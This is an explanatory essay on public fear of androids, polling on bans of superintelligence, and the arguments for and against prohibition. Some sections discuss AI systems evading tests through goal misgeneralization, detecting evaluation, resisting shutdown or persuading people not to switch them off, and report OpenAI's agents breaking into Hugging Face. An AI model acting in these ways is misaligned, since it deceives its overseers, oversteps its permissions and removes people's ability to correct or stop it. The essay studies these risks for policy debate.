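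In the second study, 51 psychology students rated all three types of robot, including on how far each blurred the boundary between people and machines. On that question, androids averaged 4.47, humanoids 2.72 and mechanical robots 1.73. Ratings of damage to humans ranged from 2.78 for mechanical robots to 4.16 for androids. Seeing the robots side by side may have widened these differences.

Ferrari and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which checks whether one measured factor accounts for the effect of another. It works roughly like this:

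1. Show that the type of robot predicts how much damage people expect.
2. Show that the type of robot also predicts a possible explanation, such as how human the robot looks.
3. Put both into one statistical model. If the type of robot then predicts much less, the explanation accounts for some of its effect.

In the first study, each step from mechanical robot to humanoid to android raised expected damage by about half a point. Once the model included how human the robot looked, the robot's type had no detectable further effect. How much mind people attributed to the robot did not explain the difference. In the second study, the blurred boundary explained only part of the effect of robot type.

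The method cannot prove the explanation, because the researchers assigned the robots but only measured what people thought of them. One of the three statements about human appearance was that the robot looked "too much like a human", which is a complaint. Someone who disliked a robot for any reason might agree with both that statement and the statements about damage.

The statement about robots soon controlling humans is the most interesting for the debate about bans. Ferrari and colleagues report similar patterns for all four statements. Photographs of an android seem to have made people somewhat readier to believe that it would take control, even though photographs reveal almost nothing about what a robot can do. This reverses the usual claim that fear of a takeover makes people want androids outlawed. Both may happen, but these experiments are evidence only for the android's effect on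 fear.

The 2020 study *I, Robot* repeated the design with groups of 55, 60 and 67 students at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using new pictures for the third group. The results again supported the idea that androids seem damaging because they look human and blur the boundary between humans and machines. In the second group, people who credited mechanical robots with more thought or feeling tended to expect more damage from them, with correlations of 0.37 for thought and self-control and 0.49 for feelings. For androids, these correlations were weak and could have been due to chance. Ferrari and colleagues also cite a Japanese study with results much like their own, which counts against the idea that only Westerners find androids threatening.

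Most participants in the replications and the second Italian study were women, including 153 of the 182 Dutch students and 49 of the 51 Italian ones. In Ferrari's larger and more balanced study, women expected more damage from robots than men did (2.91 against 2.44). The student samples may therefore exaggerate people's overall worry about robots, though not necessarily how much more they worry about androids than about other robots.

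A threat to identity doesn't always lead people to reject robots. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), videos persuaded some participants that robots could have a conscious mind. These participants saw robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness than others did (an average of 5.06 against 4.08), but not as a greater threat to jobs or safety. They still expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff, and were more interested in a robot companion. The paper concludes that people's liking for humanlike minds outweighs the threat. This result is hard to reconcile with the Dutch correlations. The experiment is better evidence about cause, because the videos changed what people believed, but someone can be comfortable with a robot waiter and still expect harm to humanity.

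The fear that these experiments measure may not last once androids become familiar, since most people have only seen them on screens. Ferrari and colleagues mention a study in which 24 people interacted with a Geminoid, and 45 of their 70 recorded comments included positive feelings. Yogeeswaran and colleagues write that people can get used to an android's appearance after a few meetings.

### How many people support a ban

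The most detailed questions about bans come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which covers sentient AI, meaning AI that could have feelings such as pleasure or pain. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, began the survey in November and December 2021 with a representative sample of 1,232 American adults. In 2023 it added a supplement on reactions to current developments, according to its *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The 2021 and 2023 waves had 3,500 respondents in total. Each of the two 2023 waves had a little over 1,100, which gives a sampling error of roughly three percentage points.

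*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives these levels of support among American adults:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Government regulation that slows AI development | 71% |
| A six-month pause on AI development | 69% |
| A ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 63% |
| A global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 64% |
| A global ban on developing sentience in AI | 70% |
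| A global ban on AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| A global ban on robot-human hybrids | 72% |

None of these proposals concerns androids. Clear majorities supported banning smarter-than-human AI with no mention of a humanlike body, so people evidently don't need to see an android to want a ban on highly capable AI. The bans on hybrids, enhanced humans and sentient AI got slightly more support than the ban on smarter-than-human AI. This may be because people want to protect the boundary around humanity, but they may also find it easy to ban things that seem remote and that they don't expect to miss.

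People may support a ban on sentient AI out of concern for the machines rather than fear. In the same survey, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. Someone who thinks a machine could suffer has a reason to stop anyone from making one, much as an opponent of factory farming may want fewer animals bred for it. People with this view would give the same poll answer as those who agree with Sanders's slogan about putting humans first, though their reasons are almost opposite.

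The Sentience Institute's survey gives some clues about why people want limits on smarter machines. In 2023, only 23% of American adults trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, and 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of its current and future versions. A person can hold those views without any opinion about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent also expected general intelligence within two years and superintelligence within five, so for many people a ban on superintelligence concerned the near future.

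In March 2022 the institute asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who follow technology closely, to predict the public's answers to five AIMS questions. *Data publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence* reports that the forecasters underestimated support for a ban on sentient AI.

Supporters of prohibition more often cite a figure from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that 64% of Americans in the institute's polling thought no one should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and that an Ipsos poll for Reuters corroborated the finding. The institute campaigns for the policy it was asking about, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with it. The independent poll is therefore valuable, but only if its questions were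 similar, because widespread worry about AI would not by itself show that people want to prohibit it.

Fear of extinction is probably not the only reason people support a ban. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In the same year, 63% of AIMS respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. If the samples are comparable, at least a fifth of the public supported the ban without being even somewhat concerned about extinction. They may have distrusted companies or worried about jobs or human identity.

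All the AIMS figures here are from before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and before anyone had introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. Opinion may have changed since.

### How wording changes the answer

The Sentience Institute tested the effect of wording. It found that 71% of people said yes when asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% said yes when asked whether they opposed it. These answers cannot both reflect settled opinions, because if 71% support such regulation, at most 29% can oppose it. The eight-point gap suggests that some people agree with whatever the question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

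Questions about bans could have the same problem. If acquiescence added eight points to the 63% who supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, the true figure would be 55%. That is still a majority, but a politician facing organised opposition would find it much less reassuring. The effect could be larger or smaller for bans, since people may have firmer or weaker views on prohibition than on regulation.

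Respondents also seem to pay less attention to policy details than lawmakers must. A six-month pause is far milder than a ban, yet support for it in the AIMS survey was only six points higher. Roussel and colleagues put support for the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause at about 60%, nine points below the AIMS figure for what sounds like the same proposal. Support may depend as much on whether the question mentions existing systems, or names a group that wants the pause, as on how long the pause would last.

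The condition in the 64% figure also makes surprisingly little difference, since support for an outright ban on smarter-than-human AI was almost identical, at 63%, in 2023. The conditional version would be expected to be clearly more popular, because people who support an outright ban would usually also support one that ends once the technology is safe, and many who reject a permanent ban might accept a conditional one. The polls had different sponsors and wording, so the comparison is rough, but both questions seem to have mostly measured a general wish for AI development to slow down.

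The same may be true of the word "global". People who worry that a ban would let foreign rivals get ahead should prefer a worldwide ban to a national one. But 64% of respondents supported the global ban on large data centres, and 63% supported the ban on smarter-than-human AI, whose reach was not specified. The proposals differ in other ways, and many respondents may not have thought about rivals at all. Asking about a ban together with its drawbacks, such as a delay to new medicines or an advantage for another country, would better test whether support would last through a political campaign.

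Another difficulty is that respondents may understand the terms differently. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 20% thought that some AI systems were already sentient, and 10% thought that ChatGPT was. Those respondents may have taken a ban on sentient AI to mean switching off products already on sale, while most others would have pictured something that does not yet exist.

### Whether the fear is correct

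Experiments and polls cannot settle whether people are right to be afraid. Yogeeswaran and colleagues raised participants' sense of threat with a false claim, since the Geminoid cannot play tennis or lift weights. Participants became more worried even though robots had not become more dangerous. People could just as easily worry too little. Participants who heard the same claim from NAO did not become more worried, but a robot with superhuman abilities would have them whatever its face looked like. If people judge machines partly by their bodies, they may worry too much about a harmless android and too little about a capable program with no body.

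An unflattering explanation of a fear doesn't refute it. Suppose most supporters of a ban on superintelligence simply dislike the idea that humans might stop being special. Legislators couldn't infer from that motive whether developers can control such a system, so the ban could still be wise. It could also be a mistake even if every supporter had thought carefully about alignment.

Surveys of experts have a milder form of the same problem. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. They also note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. Researchers' worry deserves more weight than the public's because they know more about how AI systems work, but they too are making judgements about superintelligence, which nobody has yet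 observed.

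## The argument for prohibition

Whatever moves people to support a ban on superintelligence, its defenders offer an argument that stands or falls by its premises. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Developers may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows a method that would keep it under human control.
3. If people lost control of it, they could not regain it.
4. The first serious failure may come without a safe trial beforehand.
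5. So governments should forbid anyone to build superintelligence until someone has shown that people can control it.

The argument doesn't depend on disaster being likely. Suppose someone puts the chance that superintelligence arrives in the next few decades at 50%, the chance that people then lose control at 40%, and the chance that the loss kills everyone at 50%. None of these invented numbers is above 50%, but together they give a 10% chance of extinction (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call that level of risk unacceptable in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI for many years.

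### Whether superintelligence is near

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies the first premise, claiming that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Cole Donovan (2025) compares the forecasts to those he knows from fusion energy, which always put utopia one more round of investment away. He has a point about motives, since companies that predict superintelligence also use the prediction to raise money. But fusion plants have yet to sell any electricity, while AI systems already do paid work and improved measurably during 2026.

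In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) listed fifteen human abilities that AI systems lacked or had only weakly. For each, he guessed how likely developers were to reach human level by enlarging current systems, by adding known techniques or by inventing new ones. For planning, he gave 10%, 85% and 5% respectively. He thought new techniques were the most likely route only for sentience, and he argued that a machine can be dangerous without it. These are one person's guesses, and a machine with human-level ability in all fifteen would still be some way short of superintelligence. But they suggest that a sceptic ought to name an ability that matters and that known methods can't produce.

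If Newport is right, a law that forbade only superintelligence would burden nobody, because nobody could break it. His objection matters more against laws that restrict the chips and research that bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until the danger is plain, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a system exists, a government must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another, which is much more intrusive.

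### Control

Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, bases the second premise on the way developers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside these systems. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban.

Aguirre argues that people could not control a superintelligence even if they understood today's models. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has ways to vary.

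The law seems to prove less than he wants. A taxi passenger who cannot drive still controls the one outcome she cares about, where the car goes, because the driver is willing to take her there. The fern comparison does show that people could not supervise a superintelligence step by step, so everything would depend on its goals. Aguirre writes only that uncontrollability "approaches a mathematical fact", and he hopes that someone might build a provably safe system by quite different methods.

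A more practical objection is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be dangerous to rely on. In either case, they argue, people need systems that are already aligned or that they can safely exploit. They wrote this before Anthropic's agents outdid human researchers in research on using a weak model to supervise a strong one. That result favours the objection, but people had written the scoring rubric, and writing it may be the hard part of alignment research.

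So the second premise looks sound if it means that no method is known today, but it would be much weaker as a claim that no method can exist.

### Failure without a second chance

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes two ways that switching the machine off, an obvious reply to the third premise, could fail. People might gradually come to rely on the machines until replacing them became very difficult, even if they no longer obeyed. Or the machines might become far more numerous or intelligent within a short time. In the gradual case, the switch would still work, but people would depend on the machines too much to use it, much as they now depend too much on the internet to shut it down. In the sudden case, the machine might prevent the shutdown, because staying on helps with almost any goal.

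The gradual case is harder to dismiss than the sudden one because it requires only competition between companies and between states, not a machine that pursues goals persistently.

Scher and colleagues doubt another hope, that defences will improve along with the threat, as they have against computer viruses. For some technologies, such as biological weapons, they think attack may stay much cheaper than defence. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time.

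Engineers are likely to object to the fourth premise, since they make most machines safe by testing weaker versions first. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* why such tests might mislead. In "goal misgeneralization", a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and safety tests but different behaviour afterwards. A program trained on game levels where the prize is always at the far right may learn to run right, and nobody notices until someone moves the prize. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Tests in which a system has little to gain from misbehaving also reveal little about what it would do when it had much more to gain.

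Failing a test counts against a system much more than passing one counts in its favor, so a critic may fairly ask whether anything would persuade supporters of a ban.

### From a risk to a ban

The first four premises describe a danger, but the conclusion also needs a claim about how much danger a government should tolerate. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should refrain from an action that could cause extreme harm when nobody knows how likely that harm is. They note that scientists have applied it to research on dangerous pathogens and to geoengineering. Scher and colleagues add that governments already strictly regulate risks, such as those of nuclear power, that are hundreds of times less likely than this danger and would kill far fewer people.

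Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, rejects this step. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", although he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years. Reacting after a disaster has worked well for most technologies, because enough people survive to learn from it and pass a law. It works badly when the harm is irreversible, so anyone who takes this approach here has to reject the third or fourth premise.

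The conclusion also assumes that a ban would lower the risk. Many opponents deny this because they expect less careful developers to ignore it.

### Why restrict research as well

MIRI's proposal would limit both the scale of AI training and research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for doing it anyway.

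One problem with a fixed limit on training is that steady progress would weaken it. The authors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years, a developer would need only 1/243 of the original amount, so the limit would soon allow the systems it was meant to prevent. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the authors consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

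Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like this might come with little warning. Researchers might also find an entirely different approach that needs far fewer chips, and then limits on chips would achieve very little.

Aguirre relies more on limits to computation and on legal liability. He acknowledges the same weakness, that the computation needed falls over time, and cites a study of image recognition in which it fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate the five-year saving is about a hundredfold instead of 243-fold, so his limits would need almost as much revision. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, MIRI's reasoning seems right. But it requires a law about what scientists may investigate, and that law depends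 on officials being able to separate research on more capable general AI from all other research.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre's main contribution is a test for deciding which machines to restrict. He argues that the worst dangers come from machines that combine three properties: autonomy (carrying out long or complex tasks without much oversight), generality (handling many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones) and intelligence (matching human experts). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow and not autonomous. GPT-4 was general, but by his standards neither expert nor autonomous.

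He proposes rules that get stricter as a system has more of the properties. The rules depend on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose.

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
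| Three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus an off switch nobody can remove |
| Any system above a cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only the last row is an outright ban, and countries could agree to lift it. For systems below that level, Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI", powerful systems under guaranteed human control. He defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure with a reason to believe it.

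The test does not depend on appearance. An android that does little besides greet visitors would need hardly any permission, while a program that could run a company would face the strictest rules even though it has no face.

The test's weakness is that its three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing one very hard tends to raise the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. A programmer can often do this with ordinary code that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and carries it out. Anthropic's 2026 research agents already nearly have all three properties, though people still supervise them. A regulator who adopted the test now would therefore have to apply its strict rows to existing products.

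### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, wants to build a machine called Scientist AI that is intelligent and general but has no agency. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues describe a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. They suggest using it to help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more intelligent machines more safely.

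Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how it might work:

1. Software labels the training data. Most text enters as a record that a certain person claimed something, and only measurements, computations and proofs enter as facts. An article claiming that a drug is safe thus tells the system what its author claimed, and leaves the safety of the drug as an open question.
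2. A predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given that fixed body of data. Training never rewards it for what happens after somebody reads its answers.
3. Separate code, which people can inspect, puts questions to the predictor. Before acting, the code compares the odds of harm if it acts with the odds if it does nothing, and stops if the increase exceeds a set limit.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. If the predictor estimates the odds of a serious failure at 1 to 10,000 without the patch and 1 to 100 with it, the predicted odds rise a hundredfold, so a tenfold limit would block the installation.

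The safety argument is statistical. To cause a disaster that the check misses, the predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare among all possible ones, and that nothing in training favours them. They prove that, under these assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. A hundred independent errors in the same direction would be almost impossible, but a neural network reuses the same internal machinery for many answers, so a single flaw could bias them all.

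The design is also unfinished. The 2026 paper specifies what the labelling must achieve but does not give a complete algorithm for it. The proof does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, and somebody could still build the predictor into an agent.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes a subtler problem. Once people read a prediction and act on it, the prediction helps to cause the event. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and cause one. If it forecasts calm, they might leave their money there. Either forecast could prove accurate, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. A predictor that developers scored on real outcomes could learn to choose whichever answer suited it. Bengio's group avoids such scoring by training on fixed data, and has suggested asking what would happen if the system did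 not exist. This removes the prediction's influence, but people consult a forecaster to act on its answer in a world where the system does exist.

Scientist AI is therefore a promising design for a tool, but it doesn't yet refute the second premise. It also makes a ban harder to draft. A sufficiently good Scientist AI would far exceed human ability in nearly all fields, so a law that defined superintelligence by capability alone would forbid it. Aguirre's test would allow it under supervision if it stayed below the cap on computation.

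### Machines that might suffer

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a ban for the sake of the machines. In a 2021 paper, "Artificial Suffering", he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that people could unknowingly create an enormous amount of suffering, partly because software is easy to copy.

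Metzinger sets out four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself, have states that it experiences as bad, and be unable to recognise these states as products of its own modelling. A machine that meets all four conditions experiences distress as its own.

This argument does not depend on how powerful a machine is. The moratorium would cover an android that folds towels in a care home and could not harm anyone, if its makers knowingly risked giving it such states, but it would allow a superintelligence that felt nothing. A humanlike body is also irrelevant, since Ishiguro's remote-controlled Geminoid has one but has no experiences to protect. The two bans overlap only for machines that might be both very capable and conscious, and someone can consistently support either ban without the other.

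The main difficulty is that scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Without one, a developer could claim never to have knowingly risked creating a conscious machine, and a strict regulator could suspect almost any complex system. Metzinger accepts this uncertainty and treats it as a reason to wait, but the moratorium would be hard to enforce fairly until researchers can say which designs are risky. The moratorium might also prevent happy machines from existing. Most people seem to regard that as a much smaller wrong than creating miserable ones, because a machine that is never built does not suffer from the loss.

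### What could end a ban

Metzinger's moratorium has an end date, though he would let researchers refine the moratorium and end it early or extend it. Most proposals to prohibit superintelligence instead set conditions for lifting the ban, though Miotti names none. The 2025 statement requires scientific consensus and public support. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for years of success in alignment research, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They expect this could take decades.

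Whether the ban is temporary or permanent ought to depend on the second premise, that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. If that is the reason for the ban, it should end when somebody finds out how. Only proof that control is impossible, or a conviction that people should never share the world with such machines, would support a permanent ban.

But what evidence could satisfy the condition, when the ban forbids building the machine that researchers would need to test?

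A record of success with weaker systems would help, but statistics limit how much. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which the fourth premise puts in doubt.

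Mathematical proof avoids the need for trials. Aguirre hopes that AI will help people prove, for instance, that a human can always shut a program down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs. But a proof covers only the properties people manage to define, and a program that always shuts down when switched off could still persuade people never to switch it off.

Perhaps the most convincing case would combine a theory of why a design is safe, tests in which smaller versions fail when the theory predicts they will, and some way to read a system's goals from its internal workings. Even this would fall short of certainty, so a fair condition should specify an acceptable level of risk instead. It should also name who judges whether it has been met, because a developer's own experts might announce a consensus too early, and a few opponents could withhold it forever.

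### The cost of benefits forgone

Daniel Castro argues against a ban in an article for *The Dispatch*, which the technology think tank ITIF has summarised. He says that the proposals rest on speculation, that prohibition would halt scientific progress and weaken the economy and national security, and that countries which restrict inquiry fall behind. He would rather have governments monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems. He also points out that current AI is already producing breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research.

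Those breakthroughs come from systems that would remain legal under a ban on superintelligence. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. That is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so far below MIRI's limits that a laboratory could retrain AlphaFold without permission. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could by themselves support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth. Castro's argument is stronger against the restrictions on research, which would forbid some inquiry.

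Narrower tools would probably not deliver everything that superintelligence could. Aguirre admits that cures for many diseases would come later and calls this a real drawback. He adds that almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards eventually, which is too optimistic if the wait lasts for decades. About 60 million people die each year. If a controlled superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, 120 million more people would die during a twenty-year delay, equal to 1.5% of the eight billion people alive. Counting only people now living, the delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would rise to 7.5 points.

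Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 10%, and that a ban would remove most of it, will think the ban is worth either sacrifice. Someone who puts the risk at 1% will think so only if they also count the future generations who would never be born.

Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead in AI and new powers that a government could abuse. On abuse, they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of between one and ten people. This is persuasive if superintelligence is coming, but if Newport is right that it isn't, people would accept the surveillance for no benefit.

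## The argument that a ban leaves the field to less careful developers

Someone can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still oppose a ban, because a ban may stop careful developers while less careful ones continue. If so, the ban would raise the risk it is meant to lower.

### From underground laboratories to a rival state

Vinge had already stated the argument in one sentence in 1993. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, developed it at more length in reply to Joy's call for relinquishment. He took Joy's fears seriously, and wrote that he had helped to bring these dangers to Joy's attention and had often defended Joy's forecasts against sceptics, but he objected to the remedy. He argued that giving up broad fields of technology would "only push these technologies underground", where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain the work. Less responsible people, such as terrorists,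 would then have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

Kurzweil also thought that governments would have no single project to close down. Nanotechnology, for example, results from a trend towards smaller components across all of technology, and many separate projects pursue it for different reasons. Competition drives these projects, and he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations.

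He did accept narrow bans. He supported a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. He also liked the idea of banning self-copying devices that carry their own instructions, so that each device would have to get them from a secure central server. He called this "fine-grained" relinquishment. It is hard to say whether a ban on superintelligence would count as fine-grained. It forbids only one kind of machine, but many projects are part of the trend that leads to that machine, as is also true of nanotechnology.

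By 2009 Kurzweil was also arguing that only totalitarian governments could enforce relinquishment, according to The New Atlantis (2009). That objection and the one about underground work make most sense as alternatives, because a government that searched every laboratory would leave little room for an underground. The easier the work is to hide, the harder the choice between intrusive searches and underground work. Joy and Kurzweil were thinking of pathogens that a college laboratory might make, whereas the most capable AI systems currently need enormous data centres.

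Opponents of a ban now worry much less about terrorists than about China, which doesn't need to hide because American law doesn't apply there. In October 2025 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, responded to the Statement on Superintelligence by arguing that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). AEI pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.

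Roussel and colleagues place Wu's announcement shortly after the statement, but Johnson (2025) quotes his claim that superintelligence is "the ultimate goal" from a report of September 24, about a month before the statement. So Wu was not reacting to the call for a ban. Still, his claim shows that at least one large Chinese company has the same ambition as its American rivals.

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September 2026, ITIF replied that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". Its president, Daniel Castro, warned that a decisive Chinese lead would damage America's economy and security without removing the underlying risks. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, wrote that a domestic ban would constrain America while companies such as DeepSeek continued their work. Some Democrats share the concern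 about competition with China. Arguing against a moratorium on data centres in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026) warned that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century.

These writers have changed Kurzweil's argument. He feared that the people who carried on would be reckless, while they mostly fear that China would become powerful. A very careful Chinese laboratory would resolve Kurzweil's worry but add to ITIF's, because it would be more likely to succeed. Someone who shares ITIF's view that the worst risks are speculative has little reason to care whether China is careful.

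### What the argument assumes

In its general form, the argument needs four premises, which its supporters rarely state:

1. The ban would bind only some developers.
2. The others could finish without them.
3. The others would be less careful.
4. It matters who finishes first.

A national law binds only some developers. But AEI was criticising a unilateral moratorium, and the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* doesn't name any country. Much of the objection would not apply to a treaty that the United States and China both kept, though Kurzweil's point about terrorists still would.

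How much it matters to finish first depends on whether the winner could control the machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that generally intelligent machines might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a stronger belief, which spread in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, that general AI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. But if the makers lose control of the machine, they gain nothing by finishing first. Beall (2025) told a US House committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won", though he still wanted America to out-compete China commercially and militarily.

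James Pethokoukis (2026), who wrote AEI's reply to the statement, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. He means the prospect to be alarming. In reality Chinese companies were behind, and critics of a ban now say those companies have nearly caught up, so a lead of that size in language models was evidently not decisive. A lead in self-improving machines might be decisive if the machines improved faster than a rival could copy them.

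### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how the premises fit together. Suppose a careful developer and a less careful one are racing. The careful developer has a 70% chance of finishing first, and its machine would have a 10% chance of failing disastrously. The less careful one has a 30% chance of finishing first, and its machine would have a 30% chance of failing disastrously. The total risk of disaster is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.16, or 16%.

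Now suppose a law bans only the careful developer, and the other finishes with probability *q*. The risk becomes 0.3*q*, which is greater than 0.16 only if *q* exceeds about 0.53. The ban therefore increases the risk only if the less careful developer is more likely than not to finish.

*q* can be higher than 0.3, the chance of finishing first, because a developer who would have come second may still finish once the winner has dropped out. Given enough time, *q* could approach one. A national ban therefore looks much better as a way to gain ten years than as a permanent solution.

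Suppose instead that the ban is universal, that somebody builds the machine in secret with probability *c*, and that secret work is so careless that it fails half the time. The risk is then 0.5*c*, which is below the original 0.16 as long as *c* is under 0.32. A universal ban could therefore lower the risk even if there were almost a one-in-three chance that someone breaks it, and even if only reckless people did.

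Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point for the ban on the careful developer alone:

| Change to the example | Risk without a ban | The ban makes things worse if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| The careful developer fails only 2% of the time | 0.104 | 0.35 |
| Both developers fail 10% of the time | 0.10 | Never |
| The less careful developer fails 20% of the time once it has no rival | 0.16 | 0.80 |
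| A safe win by the less careful developer counts as half a disaster | 0.265 | 0.41 |

Removing one of two equally careful developers cannot raise the risk, so Kurzweil's version of the argument holds only if the developers a ban stops are more careful than those who continue. Whether the leading laboratories are careful has to be judged from their record.

The last row is closer to the objection about China. An American who thinks Chinese supremacy would be half as bad as a disaster should add 0.105 (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5) to the harm without a ban, and count the total harm with one as 0.65*q*. This makes the ban harder to defend, but it would still do more harm than good only if the rival had more than about a two-in-five chance of finishing alone.

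The example leaves out defence. Raus argues that American companies need to keep improving their models so that people can use them against cyberattacks, and a ban on careful developers might remove the people best able to protect everyone else. He makes the point after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is an odd illustration because a leading American company built those agents.

### Whether rivals could finish without the leader

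Chinese developers currently have much less money and computing power than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, which is roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. American export controls also limit the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories can buy.

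Falling costs weaken this obstacle. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, cite a former OpenAI employee's estimate that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent now costs about $73. A developer with less money can therefore reach the same level later. If the computation needed to reach a given level falls to a third each year, as in the estimate that MIRI uses, a developer with a ninth of the computing power would be only about two years behind. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, though, and costs might fall more slowly if the leading laboratories stopped their research.

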